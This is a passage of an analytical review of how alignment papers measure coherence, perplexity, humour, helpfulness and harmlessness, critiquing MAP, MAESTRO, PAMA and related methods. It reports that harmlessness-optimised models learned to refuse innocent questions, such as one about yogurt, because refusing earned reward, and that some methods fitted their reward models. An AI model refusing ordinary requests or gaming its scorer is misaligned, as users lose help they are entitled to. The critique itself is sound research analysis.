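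## Sentence-embedding similarity as a measure of coherence

Most coherence scores in alignment experiments are calculated from the similarity between the embedding vectors of two texts, with more similar texts scoring higher. Embedding-based measures of diversity use the same calculation but give similar texts a lower score. Depending on the paper, a reply counts as coherent if it resembles the prompt, if its sentences resemble each other, or if it shares words with someone else's reply.

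### What people mean by coherence

Readers find a text coherent when its parts fit together. Its steps come in a sensible order, it is clear who "she" refers to, and no sentence contradicts an earlier one. A coherent text can still be false, as a well-organised argument that nobody has landed on the moon would be.

*HelpSteer* (2023), by Zhilin Wang and colleagues, defines coherence similarly, as consistency and clarity of expression. The accompanying dataset contains about 37,000 replies, each rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Since correctness has its own rating, an annotator can give the moon argument full marks for coherence and none for correctness.

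In *PICACO*, Jiang and colleagues treat coherence as one of four values that make up helpfulness, along with complexity, verbosity and helpfulness itself. All four names match HelpSteer's.

Human ratings of coherence can also be unreliable. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), a later dataset from the same group, annotators agreed much less on coherence than on helpfulness. This may be partly because recent models rarely write incoherent text. If nearly every reply deserves a 3 or a 4, small differences in strictness between annotators can outweigh the differences between replies.

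### How a sentence encoder learns

The usual encoder is SimCSE, which Tianyu Gao, Xingcheng Yao and Danqi Chen introduced in *SimCSE* (2021). It starts from a network such as BERT, already trained on a large body of text, and comes in two versions.

The simpler version needs no labels. During training, the network switches off a random tenth of its internal values each time it reads a text, a common technique called dropout. If it reads the same sentence twice, it therefore produces two slightly different vectors, h and h′. Training pulls these two together and pushes h away from the vectors of the other sentences in the batch. For sentence i, the quantity to minimise is

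−log [ exp(cos(hᵢ, hᵢ′) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(hᵢ, hⱼ′) / τ) ],

where the sum runs over all sentences in the batch and τ is 0.05. With such a small τ, a sentence whose cosine is 0.1 higher than another's counts about 7.4 times as much in the sum, so training concentrates on the sentences that the network finds hardest to tell apart.

The other version learns from labelled sentence triples. Given "Two dogs are running", it learns to move "There are animals outdoors" closer and "The dogs are asleep" further away. This training specifically pushes contradictory sentences apart, while the unlabelled version separates them only through the general push that separates all different sentences.

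The cosine of two vectors a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The cosine similarity of two vectors depends on their directions but not on their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96. SimCSE's vectors have hundreds of coordinates, none of which has a simple meaning.

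Gao and colleagues tested SimCSE on seven sets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity of meaning. With BERT-base, the average Spearman correlation was about 0.76 when the encoder was trained without labels and 0.82 when it was trained with them. This is strong evidence that SimCSE measures similarity of meaning. But a good answer doesn't mean the same thing as the question, and a text can't develop an idea if every sentence means the same as the one before.

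### Three formulas called coherence

Khanov and colleagues and Kanai and colleagues compare the prompt x with the reply y. If E(x) and E(y) are their SimCSE embeddings, the score is

coherence(x, y) = cos(E(x), E(y)).

*MAP* also uses SimCSE similarity for its coherence score.

Quamar and colleagues leave the prompt out. They split the reply into m sentences, compute an embedding sᵢ for each and average the similarity of neighbours:

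coherence(y) = [ 1 / (m − 1) ] Σᵢ₌₁ᵐ⁻¹ cos(sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁).

Peter Foltz, Walter Kintsch and Thomas Landauer used the similarity between sentence vectors to measure coherence in *The Measurement of Textual Coherence with Latent Semantic Analysis* (1998). They derived the vectors from how words occur together in documents, and found that the average similarity predicted how well readers understood different versions of a text. However, people wrote those texts to explain something, not to raise the similarity score.

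Dang and colleagues use no neural encoder. They compare the reply with a reference reply that people preferred, and represent each text by its word weights, a method called TF-IDF. In the usual version, the weight of a word t is

weight(t) = (occurrences of t in the text) × log(number of texts / number of texts containing t),

so a word that occurs in every text gets a weight of zero. Dang and colleagues keep only the 1,000 most frequent terms in the reference replies and take the cosine of the two lists of weights. They read a high score as a sign that the model has kept its knowledge and that its replies are still factually accurate.

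*PICACO* uses cosine similarity for almost the opposite purpose. When searching for a better instruction, Jiang and colleagues compute a cosine-based similarity between the reply, the prompt and the example conversations that illustrate the values. They subtract it from the objective because a high value suggests that the model has copied superficial details. Repeating much of the input would therefore lower a reply's score in *PICACO*, whereas the prompt–reply formula would reward it.

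### Some simple test texts

The table applies the two embedding formulas to invented replies to the question "Can penguins fly?" The scores of 1 and the undefined scores follow from the formulas, and the other scores are predictions.

| Reply | Similarity to the prompt | Similarity of neighbouring sentences |
|---|---|---|
| "Can penguins fly?" | 1 | Undefined |
| "No." | Low | Undefined |
| "No. No. No." | Low | 1 |
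| "No. Their wings work as flippers." | Middling | Low |
| "Penguins can fly. Penguins can't fly." | High | Probably high |

The copied question is useless as a reply but gets a perfect score for similarity to the prompt. "No" is correct and complete, but it contains nothing about penguins or flying. A one-sentence reply has no neighbouring sentences, so m − 1 is zero and the programmer must either leave the reply out or give it a fixed score. Leaving it out removes many short answers from the average, and giving it a zero penalises brevity.

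The reply that contradicts itself would probably score better than the one about flippers on both measures, because its two sentences share almost all their words and both concern the question. An encoder trained on contradictory pairs might lower the second score somewhat.

Sometimes a good reply has to change the subject. Suppose a user writes, "I can smell gas in the kitchen. How long should I roast a chicken?" A sensible person would answer, "Leave the house and call the gas company." A reply that listed roasting times for chickens of different sizes would probably have higher embedding similarity, both to the prompt and between its own sentences.

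Word and sentence order have little effect on the score. Averaging the similarity of neighbouring sentences gives the same result when the sentences are reversed, because each sentence keeps the same neighbours. "Crack the eggs. Beat them. Pour them into the pan" therefore scores the same as "Pour them into the pan. Beat them. Crack the eggs." Order can affect the score from the prompt–reply formula, but perhaps not by much, since even randomly shuffling the words made little difference to Larson's embedding-based surprise gate.

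TF-IDF ignores word order, so "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" have a similarity of 1. "The physician advised rest" and "Doctors recommend sleep" have a similarity of 0 because they share no words. Dang and colleagues nevertheless describe the method as robust to variations in wording. The 1,000-term limit can also hide factual errors. If neither "ibuprofen" nor "warfarin" is among those terms, "Take one ibuprofen" and "Take one warfarin" get identical vectors and a score of 1.

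### The work on contrastive search

Khanov and colleagues credit the prompt–reply formula to Yixuan Su and colleagues, who used it in *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (2022). That paper introduced contrastive search, a way of choosing each next token so that the text doesn't get stuck in a loop. From the k most probable tokens, the program picks the one with the highest value of

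(1 − α) · p(v | text so far) − α · maxⱼ cos(h_v, hⱼ),

where h_v is the model's internal vector for the candidate token v, hⱼ is the vector of an earlier token, and α sets the balance. The second term penalises a token that is too similar to something already in the text. Su and colleagues thus treated similarity between tokens as a symptom of degenerate text and similarity between the prompt and its continuation as a sign of coherence. The two can go together, but a continuation that loops on the subject of the prompt is bad by one standard and good by the other.

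Su and colleagues also asked people to rate continuations for coherence, fluency and informativeness, which provides a check on the embedding score. People rated contrastive search as more coherent than nucleus sampling, a common method that draws the next token at random from the most probable ones, and they rated human-written text highest. Such a comparison can show that a metric ranks a few methods in roughly the right order. It gives little evidence about whether the metric can pick the more coherent of two replies to the same prompt, as a reward would have to do.

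In a follow-up, *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* (2022), Su and Nigel Collier instead measured coherence as the average log-probability that a separate language model, OPT-2.7B, gave to the words of the continuation after reading the prompt. Su and Jialu Xu compared contrastive search with contrastive decoding in *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding For Open-ended Text Generation* (2022). Human raters clearly preferred contrastive search, which also had better coherence scores. These scores were also log-probabilities, so their agreement with the human raters doesn't support the embedding formula that later alignment papers adopted.

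Studies of story generation have tested automatic metrics more directly. In *OpenMEVA* (2021), Jian Guan and colleagues found that existing metrics correlated poorly with human judgements of stories. The metrics also failed to detect incoherence between sentences and did not capture knowledge such as the causal order of events. In *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (2022), Cyril Chhun and colleagues compared 72 automatic metrics with human ratings of 1,056 stories on six criteria, including coherence. The correlations were mostly weak for individual stories. Many of the metrics in these studies compare a story with a reference text, so the results apply more directly to the approach of Dang and colleagues than to the prompt–reply formula. Stories also give a writer more freedom than most questions to an assistant do.

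### Coherence scores in alignment experiments

The prompt–reply formula is good at detecting replies that have nothing to do with the prompt. Kanai and colleagues tested several methods with three language models, two reward models and two sets of prompts. Best-of-n and their own method, AISP, always scored between 0.61 and 0.68, while some failed runs of other methods scored below 0.1. Khanov and colleagues found that coherence stayed close to that of greedy decoding when their reward model had a mild influence on each token, but fell when its weight was too large. They chose a weight of 1.5 for their main results because it gave the highest average reward, although it is above the 0.5 and 1 they give as examples of a mild weight.

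Among replies that stay on the subject, the score is much less informative. When Kanai and colleagues tested Vicuna-7B on questions from Reddit with UltraRM as the reward model, RE-Control and best-of-n had similar coherence (0.654 and 0.658) but very different average rewards (−5.67 and −1.78). On Anthropic's prompts, AISP scored 0.004 to 0.016 lower than best-of-n on coherence in all six experiments, but GPT-4 preferred AISP's replies more often in three of them, was evenly split in two and preferred best-of-n by less than one percentage point in the other. Kanai and colleagues suggest that AISP doesn't always lead on coherence because reward models may not prioritise coherence. Readers may also not notice gaps this small.

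Xie and colleagues provide some evidence for such scores. They tested 18 combinations of search method and reward model and had GPT-4 compare the replies with the base model's. The table gives the range of their results, along with correlations calculated from the published averages.

| Base model | Average coherence | Replies at least as good as the base model's, according to GPT-4 | Correlation |
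|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.57 to 0.63 | 46% to 78% | 0.75 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.60 to 0.64 | 48% to 75% | 0.82 |

Methods with higher coherence scores tended to produce replies that GPT-4 preferred. This needn't mean that the score measured coherence, because GPT-4 judged quality in general, and a method that searches harder for a high reward may improve relevance along with everything else. There were also exceptions, such as a search method that lowered the coherence score from 0.60 to 0.57 with the smaller model, even though GPT-4 judged 62 per cent of its replies at least as good as the base model's.

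Similarity between neighbouring sentences can fall when reasoning improves. Quamar and colleagues had DeepSeek-7B solve school maths problems and chose the best of 30 solutions with a reward model that checks reasoning steps. The average reward rose from 0.11 to 0.31, while coherence by this measure fell from 0.53 to 0.34. A solution usually moves from one quantity to another, such as from the number of apples to their price and then to the change due. A bad solution may keep restating the question, which would make its sentences more similar on average. Quamar and colleagues don't report whether this happened, but it would explain the fall in coherence.

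On harmful questions, AdaSearch, the paper's main method, also had a lower coherence score than the model's ordinary output (0.32 compared with 0.35), although GPT-4.1 preferred its replies 87 per cent of the time. Those preferences were presumably based mostly on safety, so they don't prove that the replies were more coherent, but the adjacent-sentence score would still have been a poor guide to which replies to use.

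The word-weight score can also miss large differences in quality. On the Reddit questions, two methods that Dang and colleagues tested with Vicuna-7B both scored 0.3792 for coherence. Another language model, rating quality from 1 to 10, gave one method an average of 5.5 and the other 6.5.

### Later work on cosine similarity

Harald Steck, Chaitanya Ekanadham and Nathan Kallus questioned the use of cosines more generally in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024). They studied simple linear models of the kind used in recommendation systems, where the dot product of a viewer's vector and a film's vector predicts whether the viewer will like the film. If two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), their cosine is 0. Multiplying the first coordinate of every film by 3 and dividing the first coordinate of every viewer by 3 leaves all the predictions unchanged,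 but the two films become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine rises to 0.8. For some of these models, both versions meet the training objective equally well, so the cosine similarity of the two films is arbitrary.

This objection applies less to SimCSE, because its training objective contains the cosine. Tripling one coordinate would therefore change the training loss. The objection applies more when the vectors come from a model trained on some other task, because their cosines may not measure similarity.

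A more relevant problem for coherence is that encoders can confuse similar wording with similar meaning. Hao Wang and colleagues note in *SNCSE* (2022) that encoders trained without labels tend to overestimate the similarity of sentences that share most of their words, even if one negates the other. They train the encoder on negated copies of sentences, which it has to treat as close to the original but less close than a true match. Such encoders would help with the contradictory reply about penguins but not with the gas leak, because there the most useful reply really is less similar to the question.

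Text length limits this measure in practice. SimCSE was trained on single sentences, but replies in these experiments often run to 128 tokens, and a single vector has to represent each whole reply. Khanov and colleagues allow prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, but BERT accepts only 512 at a time, so a program that uses a BERT-based encoder has to cut the longest conversations before scoring them. If it keeps the beginning, it may lose the user's latest question.

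### Perplexity as a measure of fluency

Papers often report perplexity next to coherence, usually as a measure of fluency. For a reply of m tokens, Quamar and colleagues define it as

PP(y) = [ ∏ᵢ₌₁ᵐ 1 / p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) ]^(1/m),

where the probabilities come from a separate language model. If four tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product of their inverses is 256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of that, which is 4, as for a choice among four equally likely tokens.

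Garbled text has a high perplexity, which is how Larson's fluency check detected the shuffled replies. Spelling mistakes and broken grammar also raise perplexity, so a very high value is a useful warning, though a rare surname or an original metaphor can raise it too.

A low perplexity is harder to interpret. Once a phrase has occurred several times, a language model assigns a high probability to another repetition, so a loop becomes easier to predict the longer it goes on. Ari Holtzman and colleagues measured this in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2020), using GPT-2 to continue passages from the web. The table gives the perplexity of three kinds of text and its negative logarithm, the scale that *MAP* uses.

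| Text | Perplexity | On *MAP*'s scale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, always picking the most probable token | 1.5 | −0.4 |
| Written by people | 12.4 | −2.5 |
| GPT-2, drawing tokens at random from all those available | 22.7 | −3.1 |

The text with by far the best score was highly repetitive. Human writing scored between the repetitive text and the rambling random text, so Holtzman and colleagues looked for methods that produced text with a perplexity close to that of human writing, rather than as low as possible.

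Quamar and colleagues treat lower perplexity as better. On harmful questions it fell from 37.8 for ordinary output to 10.7 for AdaSearch, and they conclude that the method improved alignment without sacrificing fluency. That may be right, but the replies could also have become more predictable, and the paper gives no perplexity for human-written answers. A few very odd replies may also have raised the average for ordinary output. For example, three replies with a perplexity of 10 and one with 122 average 38.

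*MAP* takes the logarithm of each reply's perplexity before averaging, which reduces the effect of outliers. The same four replies would average −2.9 on its scale, equivalent to a perplexity of about 19. Converting *MAP*'s scores back into perplexities therefore doesn't make them directly comparable with averages of ordinary perplexities, even if both were calculated with the same language model.

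The perplexity formula that Quamar and colleagues give doesn't include the prompt, so a fluent answer gets the same perplexity whether or not it answers the question asked. If a program does include the prompt, the resulting fluency score is the number that Su and Collier call coherence, apart from the logarithm and the sign.

The reversed sign in *MAP* can confuse readers who are used to lower perplexity being better, but it lets users set a minimum for this score as they do for the others. Garbled replies would fall below that minimum, but looping replies would pass it easily, and excluding them would require the minimum for diversity.

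## Multi-value experiments judged by the scorers they trained on

To make a model funnier without making it less coherent, a researcher has to decide how much weight to give each score. In *MAP*, a program calculates these weights from targets the user sets. Wang and colleagues publish all six average scores for every run, so readers can see how the optimisation affected the other scores as well as the target.

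### How *MAP* calculates its weights

The program starts with the scores of 2,000 replies from the base model and works out what the averages would be if some replies came up more often than others. Reply j gets a probability proportional to exp(λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + …), where the r's are its scores and the λ's are the weights. If the resulting average for a score is below its target c, the program raises that weight, and if the average is above the target, it lowers the weight, though never below zero:

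new λᵢ = old λᵢ + α · (cᵢ − weighted average of score i),

where α is the step size. This is gradient ascent on what mathematicians call the dual problem, which is to maximise

g(λ) = λ₁c₁ + λ₂c₂ + … − log Z(λ),

where Z(λ) is the average of exp(λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + …) over the base model's replies. The function has a single peak, so the program can't get stuck on a lower one.

Suppose there are only three replies, scoring 0, 1 and 2. A target of 1.5 needs a weight of 0.83, and a target of 1.9 needs 2.38. No finite weight reaches 2, because only the best reply scores that high. When a target is out of reach, the weights never settle, but the program can move the targets back towards the base model's averages until they do.

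The calculation pools the replies to all prompts, so it can meet a target partly by giving some prompts more weight than others. If every reply to one prompt scores 0 and every reply to another scores 1, the pooled average can get arbitrarily close to 1, but a model that has to answer both prompts equally often will always average 0.5. An exact calculation would take the logarithm of Z for each prompt and average the results. Wang and colleagues prove their result for a single prompt and say that the general case poses no essential difficulty.

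The aligned models sometimes miss their targets, perhaps for this reason and because choosing among 16 candidates only approximates the exact solution. For example, Llama2-7B-chat should have kept its diversity score of 0.85, but the score fell to 0.82 when the targets for humour, helpfulness and harmlessness were at the 80th percentile.

### Scores before and after alignment

The table shows the results for OPT-1.3B. In the combined runs, the targets for humour, helpfulness and harmlessness were all at the same percentile of the base model's scores. In the last two rows, only humour had a target.

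| Target | Weight on humour | Method | Humour | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Diversity | Coherence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 2.07 | −1.47 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.43 | −3.34 |
| Combined, 50th percentile | 2.53 | Selection | 2.44 | −1.38 | 0.21 | 0.88 | 0.43 | −3.17 |
| Combined, 50th percentile | 2.53 | Fine-tuning | 2.20 | −1.80 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.41 | −2.80 |
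| Combined, 60th percentile | 6.30 | Selection | 2.48 | −1.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.43 | −3.15 |
| Combined, 60th percentile | 6.30 | Fine-tuning | 2.47 | −2.26 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.26 | −3.49 |
| Combined, 70th percentile | 12.77 | Selection | 2.49 | −1.29 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.45 | −3.14 |
| Combined, 70th percentile | 12.77 | Fine-tuning | 2.17 | −2.28 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.10 | −5.04 |
| Humour, 80th percentile | 16.44 | Selection | 2.52 | −1.42 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.43 | −3.21 |
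| Humour, 80th percentile | 16.44 | Fine-tuning | 2.08 | −2.49 | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.09 | −5.85 |

Fine-tuning for humour alone raised the humour logit by only 0.01 over the base model, while coherence fell from 0.43 to 0.09. If the logarithm is natural, typical perplexity rose from about 28 to about 350. A reader could not tell from the humour score alone that the replies had little to do with the prompts and that their wording was very hard to predict.

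The large weight may be the cause, because it leaves the penalty for moving away from the base model with little effect. In the fine-tuned models, coherence fell at every step as the weight on humour grew. Wang and colleagues used weights of only 0.72 and 1.27 when they fine-tuned for helpfulness or harmlessness alone. Those models scored about as well on their targets as selection did, and coherence stayed at 0.40 or above.

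Wang and colleagues present the combined runs as evidence that their method enhances several values at once. This is true of selection at the 60th and 70th percentiles, where all three target scores rose and the other three held steady or improved. But all three combined fine-tuned models scored lower on helpfulness than the base model. Selection does far less damage because it returns only replies that the base model wrote for that prompt.

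The film-review task went wrong in a different way. Fine-tuning for positiveness alone raised the positiveness score from 0.52 to 0.92, but lowered diversity from 0.88 to 0.73 and coherence from 0.24 to 0.17. Selection reached 0.94 without lowering diversity or coherence. The fine-tuned model's text became more repetitive but also more predictable, so its perplexity score improved from −3.36 to −3.00. Either stock phrases of praise or loops would have this effect. The perplexity score alone would therefore have recorded the damage as an improvement.

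### Percentiles and ceilings

OPT-1.3B's humour scores were already close to a ceiling, so moving humour to the 80th percentile was only a small improvement. Between the first selection run and the last, the weight on humour rose more than sixfold, while the average logit rose from 2.44 to 2.52. By the approximate conversion used earlier for this detector, going from the base model's 2.07 to 2.52 raises the probability of "humorous" from 98.4 to 99.4 per cent.

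Percentiles also depend on the model, so two models can both have humour "at the 80th percentile" and have quite different scores. When Wang and colleagues set the same target for Llama2-7B-chat, selection raised its humour logit from 0.60 to 2.21. That is a much larger change, but the result is only slightly above OPT-1.3B's score before alignment.

This affects one of *MAP*'s conclusions. The program found that OPT-1.3B couldn't reach the 80th percentile on humour, helpfulness and harmlessness together, whereas Llama2-7B-chat could. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the more complex model can be aligned more extensively with several values. Another possible explanation is that OPT-1.3B's 80th percentile for humour is so near the maximum that few replies reach it, and fewer still also score well on the other two values. The weights needed for humour alone, 16.44 for OPT-1.3B and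 2.89 for Llama2-7B-chat, fit this explanation.

The choice of scale can change which model looks funnier. Suppose one model writes two replies with humour logits of 0 and 4, and another writes two with logits of 1.5 each. The first model has the higher average logit, 2 compared with 1.5. When the logits are converted into approximate probabilities, the second model has the higher average, 95 per cent compared with 75 per cent. How funny people find the replies may not follow either scale.

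Weights have the same problem. Lee and colleagues let a user ask for a reply that is 50 per cent humorous and 50 per cent helpful, and during training they add half of each raw score. This treats one point on the joke detector as equal to one point on the helpfulness model, though there is no reason to think they are worth the same. In *MAP*, the weight OPT-1.3B needed to reach the 80th percentile was 23 times as large for humour as for helpfulness.

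### Win rates from the same scorers

Besides averages, Wang and colleagues report win rates for helpfulness and harmlessness, the share of prompts on which the aligned model's reply scores higher than the original model's. Extreme scores affect win rates less than they affect averages, but win rates come from the same scorer that guided the optimisation, so they add no independent evidence.

In their main comparison of methods, Wang and colleagues counted how often an aligned model beat the base model on both average scores. The weights calculated by their method achieved this in 55 per cent of runs with selection and 52 per cent with fine-tuning, compared with 21 and 35 per cent for random weights. Their program chose only targets above the base model's averages and classified them all as feasible, so an exact solution would have succeeded every time. The calculated weights are clearly better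 than random ones for selection, but they fall far short of the guarantee that the theory seems to offer.

The comparison also included DPO, which trains directly on pairs of replies. DPO succeeded in 27 or 9 per cent of runs, depending on its settings, and a version that averages the parameters of several DPO models succeeded in 45 or 36 per cent. These percentages are all consistent with 11 runs per setting, so a ten-point gap between methods could easily be chance.

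The comparison with DPO may also be unfair. DPO learnt from Anthropic's human comparisons and never used the two scorers, while *MAP*'s method optimised those scorers directly. *MAP* would therefore be expected to score higher even if people liked both sets of replies equally. People might also prefer *MAP*'s replies, but showing this would require human judgements, or at least a scorer that neither method had used.

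### Fronts and hypervolumes

Papers that align models to several objectives usually plot their results with one score on each axis. Each point shows the average scores of one model or setting, and the best trade-offs form the Pareto front.

When both axes are proxies, the model people would choose can fall inside the Pareto front. For example, one model might answer questions thoroughly and end with a good joke, while another chats and never jokes. If the joke detector gives higher scores to short, chatty text, the first model may get a lower humour score than the second. If their helpfulness scores are equal, the chatty model then dominates on the graph.

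Papers also differ in what a plotted point represents. Mukherjee and colleagues sort 200 test prompts into clusters, run each model on each cluster and plot one point for each pair. A point can therefore reach the front because its cluster contains easy prompts. Comparing the methods is still reasonable because they are all tested on the same clusters, but a user can't expect to get every trade-off on the front for any given question.

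Hypervolume measures a front with a single number. With two scores, it is the area between the front and a reference point at the bottom left. For points at (3, 1) and (1, 2) and a reference point at (0, 0), the rectangles from the reference point to each point have areas of 3 and 2 and overlap by 1, so the hypervolume is 4. A larger area means the method reaches higher scores, a wider range of trade-offs, or both. Mukherjee and colleagues use hypervolume as a training objective, with weighted log-likelihoods on the axes, and train several versions of a model together so that they spread along the front.

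The ranking can depend on the reference point. Suppose one method reaches (4, 1) and another reaches (2.2, 2). Measured from (0, 0), their areas are 4 and 4.4, so the second method ranks higher. Measured from (0, −1), their areas are 8 and 6.6, so the first does. Lee and colleagues place the reference point slightly below the lowest scores that any method in the comparison reached, so adding one very bad method could reverse the order of two others.

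This probably didn't affect which method came first in their own comparison. Their method, MAESTRO, trains one model on many different weightings, while a second program keeps shifting the training towards the weightings on which the model currently does worst. The table gives MAESTRO's hypervolume on prompts from the BeaverTails dataset, averaged over five training runs. Rewarded Soups and Bone Soups average the parameters of separately trained models, while Panacea builds the user's weights into the parameters of a single model.

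| Method | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Humour and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 5.54 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 4.55 |

The margins are large, and Lee and colleagues report that MAESTRO's front lies outside the others for both pairs, so it would rank first with any reference point. The order of Panacea and Rewards-in-Context on humour and helpfulness is much less certain, since they are only 0.09 apart and the results for Rewards-in-Context varied by about 0.5 between runs.

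### Helpfulness and harmlessness under other scorers

The names of the helpfulness and harmlessness models are better justified than the joke detector's, because these models were trained on people's comparisons of assistant replies, the same kind of text they score in these experiments.

Li and colleagues report an accuracy of nearly 0.8 for these scorers, which is good enough to compare two models over thousands of prompts if the errors are random. Suppose people would prefer the new model's reply on 70 per cent of prompts. The scorer would pick the new model's reply on 80 per cent of those prompts and 20 per cent of the rest, so the measured win rate would be 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62 per cent. Random errors make a real advantage look smaller but keep the better model's expected win rate above 50 per cent.

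Systematic errors are more serious, and Lee and colleagues found one. They rescored each method's existing replies with held-out reward models, which had not been used in training. On Anthropic's prompts, the models that gave most weight to harmlessness were refusing innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original harmlessness model scored these refusals well and the held-out one scored them badly, so the same reply could get a positive score from one and a negative score from the other.

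A scorer that is right about most pairs can still make this mistake every time. The models in training had learnt to refuse because refusing earned a reward. In *MAP*, a reply can also avoid harm by not answering. One of the harmlessness-tuned model's replies to a question about vaccines is a notice about journalistic standards.

Lee and colleagues consider BeaverTails the cleaner test because they see its prompts as genuinely harmful and refusal as the correct response. Their example from the dataset is less clear-cut. A user asks which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists deer, ducks and other game. With equal weights, it also tells the user to check local laws and get a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses to answer. Many people would consider the equal-weight reply the best, and perhaps also the safest.

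MAESTRO still had the outermost front under the held-out scorers on both datasets. Rewards-in-Context, which trains a model to match scores written into its prompt, did much worse than it had under the original scorers. Lee and colleagues say that it collapsed, and suggest that it had fitted the particular reward models rather than the objectives behind them. They show the drop in graphs but give no hypervolumes or other figures for its size. Rewards-in-Context already had the lowest hypervolume on BeaverTails for this pair under the original scorers, so the held-out scorers widened an existing gap.

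This is the best evidence in any of these experiments that a method's lead on its training scorers can carry over to other scorers. It would be stronger if the held-out models were known to make different mistakes from the training scorers, since reward models trained on similar comparisons may share some errors. The evidence also covers only helpfulness and harmlessness. Lee and colleagues did not rescore humour with a second detector, so their general conclusion that MAESTRO is not merely fitting its scorers lacks this support for humour.

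### Conflicts between scorers and conflicts between values

Lee and colleagues found that the harmlessness and helpfulness models ranked two replies in the same order only 26 per cent of the time, on both Anthropic's prompts and BeaverTails. The two values would be expected to conflict when a user asks for something dangerous.

But a question about yogurt involves no such conflict, because a clear answer is both helpful and harmless. If one scorer rewards refusing and the other rewards answering, they disagree because one of them is wrong. Lee and colleagues consider the BeaverTails prompts far more dangerous, yet the agreement rate was the same on both datasets. This suggests that at least part of the disagreement comes from the scorers.

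Humour and helpfulness probably conflict because the humour scorer favours brief replies and the helpfulness scorer favours thorough ones. The results in *MAP* fit this explanation. When Wang and colleagues selected Llama2-7B-chat's replies for humour, its helpfulness score fell from −1.01 to −1.26, but the same selection with OPT-1.3B raised helpfulness slightly, from −1.47 to −1.42. A deep conflict between being funny and being useful should lower helpfulness in both models, whereas a conflict between chatty and formal writing might lower it only in Llama2-7B-chat, because OPT-1.3B's replies are already chatty.

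In MAESTRO, Lee and colleagues took a model they had trained only on harmlessness and helpfulness, and changed the instructions to ask for humour and helpfulness. The model then covered most of the range between the two scores, although it had never received a reward from the joke detector. The instructions describe humour as brief and casual, so a model that had learnt to follow such descriptions could raise its humour score by changing its style.

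*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) combines the joke detector with a reward for length. Length is an unusually clean objective because a program can measure it exactly, though it isn't a human value. If the detector responded only to brevity, the two rewards could not rise together.

Their method, PAMA, is a variant of PPO. For each choice the language model makes while writing, PPO estimates an advantage, which is how much better the choice turned out than expected. PAMA sets negative advantages to zero, then weights the advantages to make their combined value as small as possible. In the simplified form that He and Maghsudi analyse, the result is the smaller of the two advantages, so PAMA reinforces only choices that both rewards favour. A choice with an advantage of 0.8 for humour and 0.3 for length counts as 0.3. If the advantage for length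 is −0.5, the choice counts as 0 and the model learns nothing from it.

With GPT-2 XL, the rewards for length and humour both rose during training. A fixed weighted sum also made the replies longer but hardly raised humour, and with a third method both rewards fell. Since GPT-2 XL's replies could become longer and still score higher for humour, the detector doesn't simply prefer short replies. Either long stretches of casual chat or a series of jokes could have earned those scores. He and Maghsudi describe the detector as giving "higher rewards to funnier outputs", but the reward curves would look the same in either case.

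They ran similar experiments with positive sentiment and length on GPT-2, and with harmlessness and length on LLaMA-2 7B. PAMA again raised both rewards more than the other methods did. Under certain assumptions, PAMA's training provably ends at a Pareto stationary point, where no small change to the model would improve every objective at once. In the humour experiment, no small change at such a point would raise both the detector's score and the word count, though one might still make the replies funnier.

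A front can also be short because the two scorers are nearly unrelated. In a summarising task, Lee and colleagues paired a general preference model with a detector of unfaithful summaries. The two agreed on 44 per cent of pairs, close to chance. MAESTRO gave nearly the same summary whatever weights the user asked for, so the front shrank to a single point. This result applies only to these two scorers and does not show that quality and faithfulness never conflict in summaries.

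### Scores as stipulated targets

A good defence of all these experiments is that the papers mostly propose algorithms, and an algorithm for balancing several objectives needs objectives to balance. The joke detector is adequate for this because it scores every method's replies by the same rule. Engineers routinely test optimisation methods on artificial functions of no interest in themselves. On this view, "humour" is a convenient label for a number, and anyone with a better measure can use that instead. Wang and colleagues say explicitly that their method does not depend on how the user defines the values.

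Human ratings would also be expensive. For each pair of objectives, Lee and colleagues compare five methods at 11 weightings with five training runs each, so people would have to judge 275 sets of replies per pair. Their opinions might vary from week to week, and another laboratory would have to hire new raters to add a sixth method.

Under this defence, Wang and colleagues can claim that calculated weights reach score targets more often than random ones, and He and Maghsudi can claim that PAMA raises two rewards where a fixed sum mainly raises one. MAESTRO took 8.95 GPU hours, compared with 102 for training a separate model for each weighting, and that result would hold even if the joke detector were useless.

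Treating the scores as arbitrary doesn't protect claims about the values themselves. If humour is whatever the detector scores, nobody has shown that the aligned models are funnier, or that humour and helpfulness trade off in the ordinary sense. Yet Lee and colleagues open their paper by claiming that human values such as these conflict, and *MAP* has "human value" in its title. Researchers who defend the detector by calling its scores arbitrary can't also explain why their results matter by treating those scores as human values.

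Even when used only to test algorithms, a stipulated target has to meet some conditions. Scores must have room to improve, and OPT-1.3B's humour scores had little, with all four selection runs between 2.44 and 2.52. The methods must also optimise the same target, which DPO did not. The ranking of methods may also change with a different scorer. Someone who chose Rewards-in-Context for its results on one pair of reward models, planning to replace them with better ones later, could find that much of its performance had depended on the original pair.

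## How optimisation separates the score from the value

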